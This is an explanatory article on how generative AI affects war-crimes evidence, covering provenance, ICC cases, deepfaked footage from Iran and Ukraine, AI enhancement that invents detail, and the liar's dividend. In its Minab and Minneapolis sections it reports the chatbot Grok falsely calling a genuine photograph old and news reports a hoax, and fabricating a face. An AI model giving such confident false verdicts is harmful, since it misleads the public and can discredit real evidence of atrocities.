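# AI and the evidence of war crimes and atrocities

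## How footage of an atrocity becomes evidence

War crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide are crimes under international law, and individuals can be tried for them in international or national courts. Prosecutors used to prove these crimes mainly with witnesses, official papers and forensic work at the scene. Since the early 2010s, they have increasingly added digital material such as phone videos, social media posts, satellite images, and files from seized phones and computers. People can use generative artificial intelligence (AI) models, which produce new images, video, sound or text on request, to add false items to the record. The existence of these models also helps a guilty person dismiss a genuine item as fake, an advantage scholars call the liar's dividend. Other AI systems help investigators search, translate and preserve what they collect.

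User-generated evidence is photos, videos, audio or text that ordinary people record on personal devices and that are later used in legal proceedings, whether or not they appeared online. Open-source evidence is information that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as a public post or a commercial satellite image. A video on a public Facebook page can be both, but one that police find on a seized phone may be only user-generated. *New evidence, new challenges* (McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen, 2026) points out that several recent trials have relied on such phone files. The study draws on interviews with twelve judges of the International Criminal Court (ICC), the permanent court in The Hague for the gravest international crimes.

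Investigators of atrocities need such material more than ordinary police do. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a manual for online investigators from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, explains why. International investigations depend on political and legal permission, so they often start long after the events. The state concerned may refuse investigators entry. Even if they get in, meeting them may be too dangerous for witnesses, and few investigators have police powers there. A bystander's video dates from the event itself, and an analyst can study it from another continent.

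### From the phone to the archive

In a hypothetical case, a woman at an upstairs window films soldiers shooting a man kneeling in the street. Her phone saves an original file that no later copy will improve on. It contains forty seconds of video and sound, along with metadata (data about the file) that give the time of recording, the phone model and, if location services are on, the coordinates of her window.

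Often nobody records an atrocity, or the recording never gets out. Phones run out of charge when the power fails, and governments and armies cut networks. Peake's *Challenges of Using Digital Evidence for War Crimes Prosecutions* describes a shutdown that affected more than six million people in Ethiopia's Tigray region during the war of 2020 to 2022. In Mariupol, Ukraine, Russian shelling destroyed the last mobile phone tower in 2022, and Associated Press reporters smuggled memory cards out of the besieged city. Poverty also limits what gets recorded. One ICC judge told McDermott and colleagues that a war like Ukraine's, where everyone has a smartphone, produces footage daily, while people without electricity, as in parts of Sudan, may record nothing. In any country, bystanders seldom film torture in detention or sexual violence.

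Suppose the woman does get her clip out. She sends it to her brother through a messaging app, he forwards it to a neighbourhood group, and a stranger there posts it publicly with a caption. Social media apps may strip the video's metadata. Platforms also often re-encode videos so that they play smoothly, and any metadata an investigator then finds describe the new file, not hers. The public post also no longer carries her name. These losses damage the video's provenance, its documented history from creation to courtroom. An analyst who finds the post weeks later can trace it to the stranger's account and perhaps no further. OHCHR prefers the phrase "first copy found online" because a platform may have removed an earlier upload, and people may have shared the video privately before anyone published it.

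Graphic footage posted online can be the strongest proof of a killing, but it is also among the material platforms are most likely to remove. Peake notes that two weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, YouTube announced it had taken down more than 15,000 videos for violating its terms of service.

Archivists try to save such posts before they vanish. Mnemonic, a non-profit, has built an archive of footage from Ukraine. Under the Berkeley Protocol, an archivist saves at least the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the whole page. It is good practice to save the video file too, along with any remaining metadata, the comments around it, and a note of who collected it, when and from which machine. The archivist also computes a hash, a short code that software derives from the file. If anyone later trims a second off the clip, the same calculation gives a different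 code. The archivist stores the untouched file, and analysts work on copies.

From this point the archive keeps a chain of custody, a record of who held each item after collection, when, and what they did to it. For the woman's clip, it might show that an archivist downloaded the file on 4 March, an analyst copied it on 9 March, and the archive sent it to prosecutors on 2 June. The researchers Mehandru and Koenig observe that courts have demanded more of this record as online material has become more important to them.

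The hash and the chain of custody cover only what happens after collection. If someone altered the clip in the neighbourhood group, or generated all of it with AI, the archive would still preserve the fake with a matching hash and an unbroken log. Archivists call an item authentic if it has not changed since they collected it, but lawyers use the word differently, as explained later.

Some witnesses can skip the intermediate steps. The International Bar Association created an app, eyeWitness to Atrocities, that records footage directly and stores it securely without publishing it. In 2023 the ICC launched OTPLink, a website where people can submit potential evidence to its prosecutors. If the woman had used either one, investigators would have received a file much closer to her original.

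### Who investigates, and how sure they must be

Several kinds of institution might now use the clip as evidence. At the ICC, the Office of the Prosecutor investigates when a member state or the UN Security Council refers a situation, or on its own initiative with the judges' permission. It must look for evidence that clears a suspect as well as evidence that incriminates, and disclose what helps the defence.

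National courts also try these crimes, sometimes under universal jurisdiction. This principle allows a state to prosecute the gravest international crimes wherever they took place and whatever the suspect's nationality. Several states have set up specialised war crimes units for these cases.

UN commissions of inquiry and fact-finding missions report facts, draw legal conclusions and make recommendations, which are not binding but can be very influential. They do not convict anyone. The UN has also created two bodies whose work is closer to prosecution. The International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism (IIIM) deals with crimes committed in Syria since March 2011, and the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM) does similar work on that country. Both collect and preserve evidence and prepare files for courts elsewhere, as neither has judges of its own.

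Human rights groups such as Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the online research group Bellingcat often reach footage first. They cannot summon witnesses or search premises, so they work from public material and what people choose to give them.

Material moves between these bodies. The UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar used open-source information and first-hand accounts, and its mandate required it to give its information to the IIMM. The Gambia then relied on the mission's reports when it sued Myanmar for genocide at the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. OHCHR cites this history as a reason to collect every item as though it might end up in court, since nobody can know at the outset which court that will be.

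The bodies differ in how sure they must be before they act:

| Who decides | What they decide | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|
| ICC judges before trial | Whether to order an arrest | Reasonable grounds to believe |
| ICC judges before trial | Whether charges go to trial | Substantial grounds to believe |
| ICC trial judges | Guilt | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| National criminal courts | Guilt | The country's criminal standard, often beyond reasonable doubt |
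| UN commissions of inquiry | What happened and which laws it broke | Most commonly reasonable grounds to believe |
| IIIM and IIMM | What goes into a case file | No verdict; the court that receives the file applies its own standard |
| Human rights groups | What to publish | Whatever standard the group sets itself |

The woman's clip and one neighbour who recognises the street might satisfy a commission of inquiry that soldiers killed a prisoner. A criminal court would also want to know which soldiers did it and who ordered it. Lawyers call proof of the killing "crime-based evidence" and proof that ties a particular accused to it "linkage evidence". Bystander footage tends to be better as crime-based evidence, because a commander who was miles away will not appear in it.

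### What the clip must survive in court

The prosecutor first has to authenticate the clip, which means showing that it records the shooting the prosecution says it does, in that street and on that day. The simplest way is to call the woman to testify. If nobody can find her, an analyst can explain how the buildings in the frame match satellite images of the street (geolocation), or another witness can confirm the scene from memory. The ICC's technical protocol also requires parties to attach metadata to each digital item, including the identity of the source and the chain of custody in chronological order, according to The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters*.

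Evidence is admissible if a court may consider it. International criminal tribunals generally ask whether an item is relevant, whether it helps to prove or disprove a disputed fact, and whether its value as evidence outweighs any unfairness to the accused. If an investigator obtained a video by breaking into someone's account, the defence could ask the judges to exclude it, because a violation of privacy is one of the few grounds for exclusion at the International Criminal Court.

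Weight is how much an item counts once the court considers it. One judge whom McDermott and colleagues interviewed gave the example of someone filming from a kilometre away with a shaking phone. Such a video may be genuine but prove almost nothing.

Courts can also go wrong by asking too little. The Asser Institute's *Assessment of digital evidence*, guidance for war crimes trials in Ukraine, includes the case of *Ciorap v. Moldova (No. 5)*. Officers allegedly ill-treated someone during a search, and the European Court of Human Rights faulted the national authorities for never obtaining the original video of the search and for relying on an incomplete copy that might have been manipulated.

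### What generative models can make

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that AI has wholly or partly generated, and a deepfake is synthetic media that gives a realistic but false picture of a person or event. Faking the woman's clip once took actors, a location or real skill with editing software. Now a written sentence can be enough, and McDermott and colleagues name OpenAI's Sora and X's Grok as models that turn a simple text prompt into video or images. Voice-cloning programs can imitate a speaker from a short sample of speech, so a forger could use one to invent a commander's radio message. A language model can draft a military order in convincing official prose, and an image model can render it as a photographed sheet of paper with a letterhead, stamp and signature. People forged documents before AI (one ICC judge recalled fake judgments with real judges' signatures pasted on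 to them), but they needed more time and left more traces. AI can also fake satellite images, such as the one on the cover of the Berkeley Protocol, a deepfake that Ahmed Elgamal made on an AI platform in or before 2020. The small visual errors that used to give synthetic media away have become rarer as the models have improved, and making them takes no technical training.

### The first ICC cases

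By 2013, the ICC was using Facebook material to show links between people it suspected of tampering with witnesses. Footage of the crimes themselves became prominent with the case of Ahmad Al Faqi Al Mahdi, who took part in destroying historic mausoleums in Timbuktu, Mali, in 2012. The prosecution relied on video of the destruction. Al Mahdi pleaded guilty, and in September 2016 the court convicted him as a co-perpetrator of a war crime against cultural property. Because he admitted the charge, his lawyers had no reason to dispute where the videos came from or call their own expert, and the judges never had to choose between conflicting accounts of the footage.

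On 1 August 2017 the ICC prosecutor asked for the arrest of Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a commander in the Al-Saiqa Brigade, an elite unit fighting in and around Benghazi, Libya. The court's *Warrant of Arrest* (2017), issued two weeks later, describes seven filmed incidents in which 33 people died. In some of the videos Al-Werfalli shoots captives himself. In others he sweeps his left hand towards the ground and armed men open fire. The last shows the execution of twenty people in orange jumpsuits. It was posted on 23 July 2017, nine days before the prosecutor's request.

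Peake describes the judges as relying on videos from Facebook, and the case is widely known for that reason. The judges' own list of evidence also includes witness interviews, internal orders and reports by international organisations and non-governmental groups. The videos also had gaps in their provenance. According to *And So It Begins… Social Media Evidence In An ICC Arrest Warrant* (2017), an early commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, it was unclear whether the brigade itself or a third party had posted them.

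The judges wrote more about authenticity the following year, when an eighth video led to the ICC's *Second Warrant of Arrest* (2018). The video shows a man shooting ten blindfolded people in front of a Benghazi mosque in January 2018, the day after a double bombing there. The prosecutor submitted a report from an independent institute, whose experts had found no trace of forgery in the locations, weapons or people on screen, and a witness confirmed the place. The video shows the killer mainly from behind, so to identify him the judges also relied on other evidence, including a statement by a spokesman for Al-Werfalli's side that Al-Werfalli had admitted the killings.

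This was careful work, but only the prosecutor took part in it, and no defence expert examined the footage. The judges needed only reasonable grounds to believe that Al-Werfalli had committed the alleged crimes. He never appeared in The Hague. Unidentified gunmen reportedly shot him dead, and the court closed the case more than a year later. According to the news report *ICC says Libya militia suspect dead, drops case*, the judges established his death partly from photographs and social media material.

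### Guidance without binding force

The Berkeley Protocol (2022) is a manual for people who gather material online, based on more than 150 consultations with experts. It divides their work into six phases: searching, a preliminary assessment of what to collect, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. The Protocol says investigators should document each phase well enough to explain it in court. To verify an item, they should examine its source, file and content, and check that the three are consistent. The Protocol also warns against collecting in bulk, because prosecutors may have to review everything and disclose much of it to the defence. It recommends no particular software because tools change faster than principles.

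The *Leiden Guidelines on the Use of Digitally Derived Evidence* (2022) draw on selected judgments and case documents from international criminal tribunals. *Digital evidence and fair trial rights at the International Criminal Court* (de Arcos Tejerizo, 2023) describes them as setting out what lawyers should consider before they submit digital evidence. *Using the Leiden Guidelines to Address Key Issues in Digitally Derived Evidence* (Opinio Juris, 2022) describes courts as treating such evidence inconsistently at best, and at worst without any useful guidance.

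Neither the Berkeley Protocol nor the Leiden Guidelines binds a court. No international legal rules deal specifically with digital evidence, as the Asser Institute notes, so judges apply the general rules of evidence. They can reject a video that an archivist saved exactly as the Berkeley Protocol recommends and admit one that somebody saved carelessly, though poor handling is likely to reduce its weight. The Leiden Guidelines call themselves a primer, not a statement of current best practice. The research for them stopped in December 2021, before the public had tools that turn a written prompt into realistic video.

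## How generated and altered material gets into the record

By 2026, people had used generative tools to fake most kinds of image that atrocity investigators rely on. Some generated a whole scene, while others altered part of a real recording, which tends to make the fake harder to detect.

### Wholly generated scenes

Iranian authorities killed thousands of people in January 2026 while suppressing protests, and little footage of the killings left the country. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained people who had filmed the protests. Contacts in Iran sent photographs of blood on a pavement in Shiraz to WITNESS, a human rights group that works on video evidence. The photographs showed only the ground because anyone who raised a phone higher risked attracting notice.

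In April, Eyal Yakoby, a pro-Israel commentator with a large following, posted an image on X of blood-soaked streets in Tehran and presented it as a scene from the January killings. Users shared it thousands of times, but an AI model had almost certainly made it. Full Fact's *Fake image of people cleaning blood off street in Iran shared online* lists the errors: a broom in the foreground blended into a hose, lines that should have met at one vanishing point did not, and the shop signs were nonsense. No credible news outlet had published the picture.

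The scene in the April image resembled real events. A woman in Tehran had watched cleaning crews wash protesters' blood off the streets of her neighbourhood, but thought it too dangerous to take a photograph. In a case file, the April image would have been false evidence for a largely true claim. Other fakes from the same period follow this pattern. The Iranian embassy in Austria posted a picture of a child's bloody backpack and linked it to the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran. The bombing was real, but the picture was AI-generated, as PolitiFact reports.

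Investigators would find it harder to reject a picture with a caption, a date and an agency credit than an anonymous post on X. In early March 2026 ANP, the largest Dutch news agency, withdrew about 1,000 photographs related to Iran because it suspected that some were AI fakes. Baig and Kietzmann (2026), in *Fact check*, trace the suspect images to SalamPix, an Iranian photo agency. The images passed through a French agency and then larger agencies to newsrooms including *Der Spiegel* and the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW). One image, whose caption described security forces firing on protesters in Tehran on 8 January, showed a gunman in black with mismatched shoes and a piece of his right hand missing. Each buyer had trusted its supplier, and DW alone receives about 140,000 agency images a day. An investigator who finds such a picture in a reputable archive years later might well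 take the agency's name as proof of provenance.

A generated scene can also make an attack look more precise than it was. When Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran in June 2025, its foreign minister posted a video of what looked like a precise strike. The video was a suspected AI fake, but the BBC and Sky News shared it almost at once, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank. Human rights groups reported that the attack killed prisoners and people living nearby, and that visiting relatives were among the casualties. The video would have misled a court deciding whether the attackers had taken enough care to spare civilians.

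### Changes to real footage

With a technique called in-painting, a user marks part of a picture and a model fills that part with something that fits the surroundings. The user can add a rifle or remove a person while the rest of the picture stays as the camera recorded it. *Deepfakes in the Dock* (Vazquez Llorente, 2024) gives the example of illegal ammunition inserted into a picture of a civilian area, which could mislead an investigation.

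Russian soldiers and pro-war bloggers have produced the largest documented set of such edits. Bern (2026), in *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*, examined them for the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a US research group that maps the fighting. The institute identified 35 videos, published between June and August 2026, that were probably generated or altered with AI to show Russian control of places Russia had not taken. Often the makers added soldiers waving a Russian flag to authentic footage.

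In July, a blogger posted a video that appeared to show a soldier with a flag outside Bilyi Kolodyaz, a settlement in Ukraine's Kharkiv region. The Insider's *OSINT analysts say Russian military used AI to fake territorial gains* reports that analysts at the research project GeoConfirmed concluded that someone had added the soldier to real footage from a reconnaissance drone. He was much too large for the landscape, and then he vanished. A week later, the Russian defence ministry announced that its troops had taken the settlement, while the Ukrainian general staff placed them 10 kilometres away.

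The ministry itself circulated a video of a soldier waving a flag from the window of a ruined building in Dobropillya, a town in the Donetsk region. Partway through, the flag jumps, as if someone had reattached it to the pole by its other edge. Ruslan Leviev of the Conflict Intelligence Team, an investigative group, said video compression could not explain the jump. Nearly three weeks after President Putin announced the town's capture, Ukrainian forces still held lines inside it. The *Financial Times* reported these cases on 9 November, and *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) summarises its findings. On 15 November a Russian blogger posted a clip of a supposed artillery strike in Druzhkivka. ISW considers this clip AI-doctored too, according to *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (Katola, 2026).

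ISW's Daniel Mealie thinks that individual combat units make these videos on their own initiative. People familiar with the Kremlin told the *Financial Times* that commanders are under pressure to report victories. Neither explanation has much to do with courts, but the videos could still mislead them, because responsibility for a killing may depend on which army held the street that day. The videos also weaken geolocation, because their backgrounds are real. Federalna's *Ruske snage koriste umjetnu inteligenciju za lažno prikazivanje uspjeha na frontu* (2026) points out that finding the place no longer proves that troops were there.

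Some people alter a genuine picture so that viewers will reject it. In April 2024 someone used AI to add a third leg to a picture of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza, and others shared the result as proof that pictures of Palestinian victims were fake. Alimardani and Rigot report that the investigator Tal Hagin found the original, but that the altered copy kept circulating.

Just Security's *Truth, Trust, and AI* also describes how a convincing fake voice could change the meaning of a real video. A commander's cloned voice, added to real footage of a killing, could pass for evidence linking the commander to the crime. There is no well-documented case of this in an atrocity investigation so far. WITNESS did receive tips about two audio files and a video from official channels of the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group, or of its leader. The experts it consulted found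 no sign of AI, though they cautioned that their tools are less accurate in languages other than English.

### Satellite images

A user can copy a real satellite image from Google Earth and have an AI tool add smoke or rubble. Few people know what a real satellite image should look like, and many assume that such images must be hard to fake because they are hard to capture. Brady Africk, an analyst quoted in DW's *Fact check* (2026) on satellite fakes, says that the difficulty of capturing an image has no bearing on how hard it is to fake.

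During the Iran war of 2026, the *Tehran Times*, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted "before" and "after" images of what it said was an American radar in Qatar destroyed by an Iranian drone. The post had over 950,000 views. The first image was a genuine Google Earth picture from February 2025, but it showed a US naval base in Bahrain. The second was an AI-altered version of the same picture, in which buildings changed shape. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reports that Google's detection tool found a hidden watermark from Google's own AI in the second image. Iran had attacked the Bahrain base, and genuine satellite images show the damage.

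An account on X used stolen logos to pose as MizarVision, a Chinese firm that analyses satellite images, and posted a forged picture of a burning refinery in Qatar. The layout of the oil tanks was real, but the plumes of smoke were all at nearly the same stage, which suggested that someone had copied one plume several times.

An investigator can guard against such fakes by getting the image from the satellite's operator or by checking it against another company's image of the same place. Both checks became harder during the war because many providers restricted public access to detailed images to prevent their use for targeting.

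### What enhancement invents

On 24 January 2026, federal immigration agents in Minneapolis shot dead Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old nurse. Bystanders filmed the killing from a distance and with obstructed views, much as they film killings in war, though this was not a war crimes case. Someone then ran a dark, blurred frame from one of the videos through an AI tool to make it clearer.

Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, compared the result with the original frame. In the result, one agent was missing his head and hands. Another agent's hand, sharp enough to show a wedding band, appeared where his head should have been, and a pile of metal objects lay on the ground. None of this detail was in the blurred original. Some users saw a gun in Pretti's right hand and shared the image as proof that he had threatened the agents. A retired US general was among those who posted it, according to Briceño (2026),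 in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun*. Verified footage showed that Pretti was holding a phone. He had been carrying a holstered gun, but an agent had already taken it.

AFP's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026) reports that Senator Dick Durbin, on the other side of the argument, displayed the same picture on the Senate floor while condemning the killing. His staff had not realised it had been edited, and his office later admitted the mistake.

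These errors follow from how AI enhancement works. Suppose a man's hand fills a patch of ten pixels by ten, with a dark smudge in the middle. The smudge could be a phone, a wallet or a pistol. Brightening the picture changes the recorded values by a fixed rule, so the smudge remains a smudge. An AI enhancer draws a plausible object based on what usually goes with similar patches in the sharp pictures it was trained on. The result looks more reliable than the blur, but the added detail comes from those other pictures and gives no further information about what the man was holding.

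Using AI to reveal a face carries the same risk. After an agent shot another Minneapolis resident, Renee Good, earlier that month, users asked Grok to reveal the agent's face, and it produced a completely different person. Investigators often have footage of gunmen who are masked, far away or turned from the camera. A 2018 video from Benghazi, for example, showed the killer mainly from behind. An AI enhancer would probably invent a face for him too, and someone might then identify the wrong person from it.

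Thompson could identify the invented details only because an unenhanced copy of the video survived. If people save and repost the enhanced copy instead, an investigator may never see the original. National courts have begun to rule on whether parties may use AI-enhanced video, as discussed in a later section.

Ordinary phones already do a milder version of this. Many recent models merge several exposures taken in quick succession and use trained models to remove noise and sharpen edges before saving the picture. At high zoom, some also generate detail that the lens did not capture. The woman at the upstairs window would get a processed file without asking for one. Because AI has processed a great many genuine photographs, it is more useful to ask whether the processing could have changed the detail in dispute than whether AI was used at all. Noise reduction will not add a soldier to an empty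 street, but it might smooth away a unit badge a few pixels wide.

### Old footage, false captions and staging

Most of the older ways to deceive people with footage don't require AI. Dawn (2026) reports that in January 2026 people passed off a video from Greece as a demonstration in Iran, and one from Nepal as an Iranian protester tearing down a flag. One ICC judge told McDermott and colleagues about a television channel that broadcast footage from Syria and falsely claimed it came from Ukraine. Another judge worried about staging, where unaltered footage shows an event that people acted out. Ukrainian officials describe a version of this near Dobropillya, where they say Russian soldiers slip into the edge of a village in pairs just to film themselves with a flag.

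The available counts suggest that AI fakes are still a minority, though a growing one. In the first days of the 2026 Iran war, Full Fact's *AI images, old videos and false viral claims* (2026) identified at least 15 miscaptioned videos and 8 AI-generated images. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) tracks the output of fact-checkers on a larger scale. AI-generated content was the subject of 210 of 1,722 fact-checking articles (12%) in October 2025 (EDMO, 2025), 252 of 1,605 (nearly 16%) in December (EDMO, 2026), and 15% in June 2026 (EDMO, *Monthly Report no. 1*, 2026).

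These figures cover every topic, and EDMO thinks a craze for AI videos of football fans probably pushed up the June figure. The figures also depend on what fact-checkers choose to examine. War may produce a different mix. The *New York Times* found more than 110 separate AI fakes in the first two weeks of the Iran war, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral*. None of these counts measures what is in investigators' archives.

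Miscaptioned and staged videos, which predate generative AI, call for different checks. An analyst can often expose a miscaptioned video by finding an earlier copy online, but a newly generated scene has no earlier copy. Staged footage may pass every technical test because it is a real recording made at the claimed place and time. Only outside evidence, such as other witnesses or reports of who controlled the area, is likely to expose it.

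### What has reached a case file

Nearly all the fakes described so far caused harm in public debate. No court is publicly known to have relied on an AI-fabricated item in an atrocity trial. The ICC judges McDermott and colleagues interviewed between October 2022 and March 2025 mostly spoke of deepfakes as a future problem. One said the court was "the prime target for something like that", and another was sure the court would face the problem at some point.

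This is less reassuring than it sounds. Few ICC trials have relied heavily on user-generated evidence, so there have been few chances for a fake to get in. The interviews also ended before the Iranian and Russian fakes of 2026, and any count of fakes leaves out those that nobody detected.

An edited photograph has reached the European Court of Human Rights, in a case that Ukraine and the Netherlands brought against Russia. The court had a picture of a Russian soldier that helped to place his unit near the site of artillery attacks in 2014. Just Security explains that the soldier had replaced his profile picture with an edited version, which lacked the number on a tank behind him.

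Fabricated recordings have also got into ordinary American cases. Heaton, Cleary and Navin's *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* describes *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California civil case in which the plaintiffs submitted deepfake videos as genuine testimony and the judge noticed that the witness's face barely moved. In *United States v. Hernandez*, a more worrying case, a confidential informant gave federal prosecutors false audiovisual evidence, which may or may not have been made with AI, and an innocent person was indicted. The truth came out only at the informant's sentencing, according to Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*.

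ICC judges expect the party that submits an item to check it first. One told McDermott and colleagues that professional duties would stop a lawyer from submitting evidence the lawyer knew to be fake. But a lawyer could still submit a fake they believed was real. Competent checking would probably have stopped the Tehran streets image, which had no traceable source and visible errors. A SalamPix photograph would have been harder to catch, at least until someone asked to speak to the photographer. A small edit to real drone footage is harder still to detect, because the terrain, weather and shadows all match. In *Hernandez*, the prosecutors knew exactly where the material came from, but their source was lying.

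Checks are also likely to be lightest on items that nobody disputes. One judge said that, for efficiency, a party should not have to prove that an item is authentic if the other side does not contest it. This approach depends on the defence having the time and expertise to notice a fake, and defence teams at the ICC are often short of both.

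## How real evidence is dismissed as fake

The liar's dividend can help a guilty person who never uses AI. He only has to call a genuine video fake and hope that some viewers believe him and others give up trying to decide whether it is real.

### The liar's dividend

The term "liar's dividend" comes from two American law professors, Chesney and Citron (2019), who described in *Deep Fakes* two ways a liar can benefit from the technology. He can produce an altered recording that contradicts the accusation, such as a video that places him in another city. They thought this risky, since someone might expose the forgery. Or he can denounce the real evidence as a deepfake. They argued that this second lie becomes more believable as the public learns about deepfakes, because people who have learned to doubt recordings will doubt real ones too. They also expected people to doubt selectively, using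 the existence of deepfakes as a respectable reason to reject videos that show something they dislike.

The term fits atrocities imperfectly because it suggests that the guilty person tells the lie. In the wars described below, most of the people who called footage fake had no part in the crime, and some sincerely believed it was fake, but their claims still benefit the perpetrator.

Anyone can type "AI" under a photograph in seconds without explaining why. Showing that the photograph is real can take days, because somebody has to find the earliest copy, match the location and, if possible, reach the photographer. Alimardani and Rigot call the time in between an "interval of doubt". In their view, a false accusation has succeeded if it creates one, even if fact-checkers later disprove it. The correction may also not reach the people who saw the accusation. Chesney and Citron cite a study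 of Facebook users in which those who had read a false story almost never read the article debunking it.

### The graves at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Iranian authorities reported around 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. On 2 March Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted an aerial photograph of rows of small graves, which he said were for more than 160 girls.

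According to Alimardani and Rigot, some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called the photograph AI-generated. Others used the older excuse that it was taken somewhere else. On 3 March Shashank Shekhar Jha, an Indian lawyer and political influencer, told a politician who had shared the photograph that it showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. His reply received more than 600,000 views, according to Alt News' *Mass burial of students in Iran*. The next day Jha said the same about a second picture of the site.

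Alt News, an Indian fact-checking organisation, traced the first photograph to Araghchi's post and found that Reuters had published it too. Alt News then compared pictures of the burial site with Google Maps and established that they showed the cemetery in Minab. Other investigators confirmed that the photograph was authentic.

People had some reason to be suspicious. The aerial photograph came from a government with a long record of lying about its own violence. An AI-generated image of the burials was also circulating. Full Fact found that the account behind the earliest copy it could trace acknowledged that the image was synthetic. Anyone who had seen an expert debunk that image might easily have assumed that the photograph was fake too.

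The AI chatbot Grok made the confusion worse when X users asked it about a news photograph of the destroyed school. Grok wrongly answered that the picture was old, and others linked it to a 2021 attack in Kabul. According to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*, Grok repeated the error for hours and called the news reports a hoax. *Incorrect Grok answers amid Gaza devastation show risks of blindly trusting AI* (Combs, 2025) had reported a similar failure the previous August, over a photograph of an emaciated child in Gaza that Senator Bernie Sanders had shared.

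The verified photograph is good evidence that people dug many graves in Minab's cemetery that week, but it cannot establish how many children died or who fired the missiles. A court would need other evidence for both. Eikdar (2026), in *What Happened at the Bombed School in Minab?*, noted that the pictures of the graves did not look AI-generated but showed far fewer than a hundred graves, while the official death toll was much higher. The frame may have left out part of the site, or some families may have buried their children elsewhere.

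### A blanket and a pair of sandals

In May 2025 Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old from northern Gaza, posted a photograph of himself with an appeal for money to feed his family. Rev. Howard Arson, a pseudonymous account with more than 20,000 followers on the social network Bluesky, pointed to the words "pealistic" and "spfcation" on Ismail's blanket. Image models often garble lettering, so Arson suspected that someone had asked a model for a realistic blanket and that Ismail did not exist.

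Ismail's mother had bought the blanket at a market before the war. Makers of cheap textiles often use English as decoration without checking the spelling. Ismail posted more photographs and a video of the blanket, but the accusations continued. In Gizmodo's *The Rise of AI Is Making Life Even Harder for Real People*, he said that people trusted his accuser because of the account's standing, and that he had no comparable following. Gizmodo confirmed that he was real through a video call in which he walked around the room and showed the view from his window. He also supplied his Palestinian identity card, and the fundraising site GoFundMe separately verified his campaign. Arson took the accusation down but remained sceptical, and declined to give Gizmodo a real name.

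Ismail's photograph was a plea for help, and nobody had offered it as proof of a crime. People applied the same kind of scrutiny to a photograph that might have been such proof, which shows Sahar AlAjrami and two of her children sitting in rubble in Gaza. Her sandals carry a panda's head and the words "HAPPY LUCKY rlorE DNUI", which many people took as a sign of AI. Arson, who had also thought the picture fake, later found the same sandals in an advertisement that a shop in Benghazi had posted in June 2022, before AI image generators were widely available. The online argument was about the sandals, but a war crimes investigator would have wanted to know about the plaster on the leg of AlAjrami's son Odai, aged 10. According to Gizmodo, an Israeli drone had shot him in the foot.

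Both mistakes came from treating garbled text as a sign of AI. This rule of thumb used to work fairly well because garbled text was common in early AI images. But it is also common in real photographs, especially those taken where few people read English. As the models improve, garbled text will become rarer in fakes but not in real photographs, so a growing share of the images that viewers reject because of it will be real.

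### Doctoring a picture so that people reject it

Ismail's accusers found their supposed proof in a real picture, but other people have manufactured theirs. The best-known case is the picture of the injured man at Al Shifa Hospital with the added third leg. According to Tahaqaq's *As part of the “Pallywood” campaign*, the photographer Mahmoud Shalha took the original on 1 April 2024. Pro-Israel accounts posted the altered version with jokes about a miraculous three-legged man. "Pallywood", a blend of "Palestinian" and "Hollywood", is a slur that accuses Palestinians of staging their suffering.

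Whoever altered this picture, or at least whoever spread it as proof of Palestinian fakery, needed viewers to notice the forgery and blame the victims for it, whereas most forgers want their work to pass as real. Soham Shah, a fact-checker at Logically Facts, found the same two men in a report by Al Jazeera Arabic, where the injured man has two legs. Shah could answer the claim only because another camera had filmed the same people. If a witness had sent out a single photograph and then lost the phone, the doctored copy might have been the only one an investigator could find.

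People have since used the method against other victims. Mahmoud Abu Foul, a Palestinian, lost his sight because of torture in Israeli custody, according to Misbar's *Mohammed Mushtaha Caught Between Pro-Israeli and Pro-Palestinian Misleading Narratives* (2026). Pro-Israel accounts circulated altered images of him as proof that he could still see. After the attack at Bondi in Sydney in December 2025, somebody used AI to remove the head bandage from a hospital photograph of Arsen Ostrovsky, a wounded survivor, that the Israeli embassy had posted. AAP's *Wounded Bondi survivor again being targeted with AI-generated images* describes posts that presented the altered photograph as evidence that he was an actor.

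### The cheering crowd in Rafah

In late May 2025, the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation (GHF), an aid group backed by the United States and Israel, released a 17-second video from its food distribution site in Rafah. A man in a camouflage face covering makes a heart sign in front of a large crowd of Palestinians, who are waiting behind fences and cheering. Many users called the video AI-generated, and some of their posts drew millions of views, according to The Daily Wire's *Internet Trolls Convince Themselves That Video of Gazans Cheering U.S. Aid*. That article is a partisan account, and The Daily Wire had itself shared the clip.

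NBC News matched the light poles and fences in the video to satellite images and to drone footage from the Israeli military. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, found no sign of AI. According to NBC Miami, he noted that objects stayed the same when the camera panned away and back, which AI models struggled with at the time. The shadows were consistent, and the sound of the wind fitted the scene.

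The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation (GHF) could have ended much of the argument over the video's authenticity by releasing the original file. Instead, it sent Gizmodo a screenshot of the metadata, which listed an iPhone 15 Pro and a location in Gaza. A screenshot is weak evidence because anyone can edit one. Gizmodo asked for the raw video but did not get it, and GHF never put Gizmodo's reporter in touch with the cameraman.

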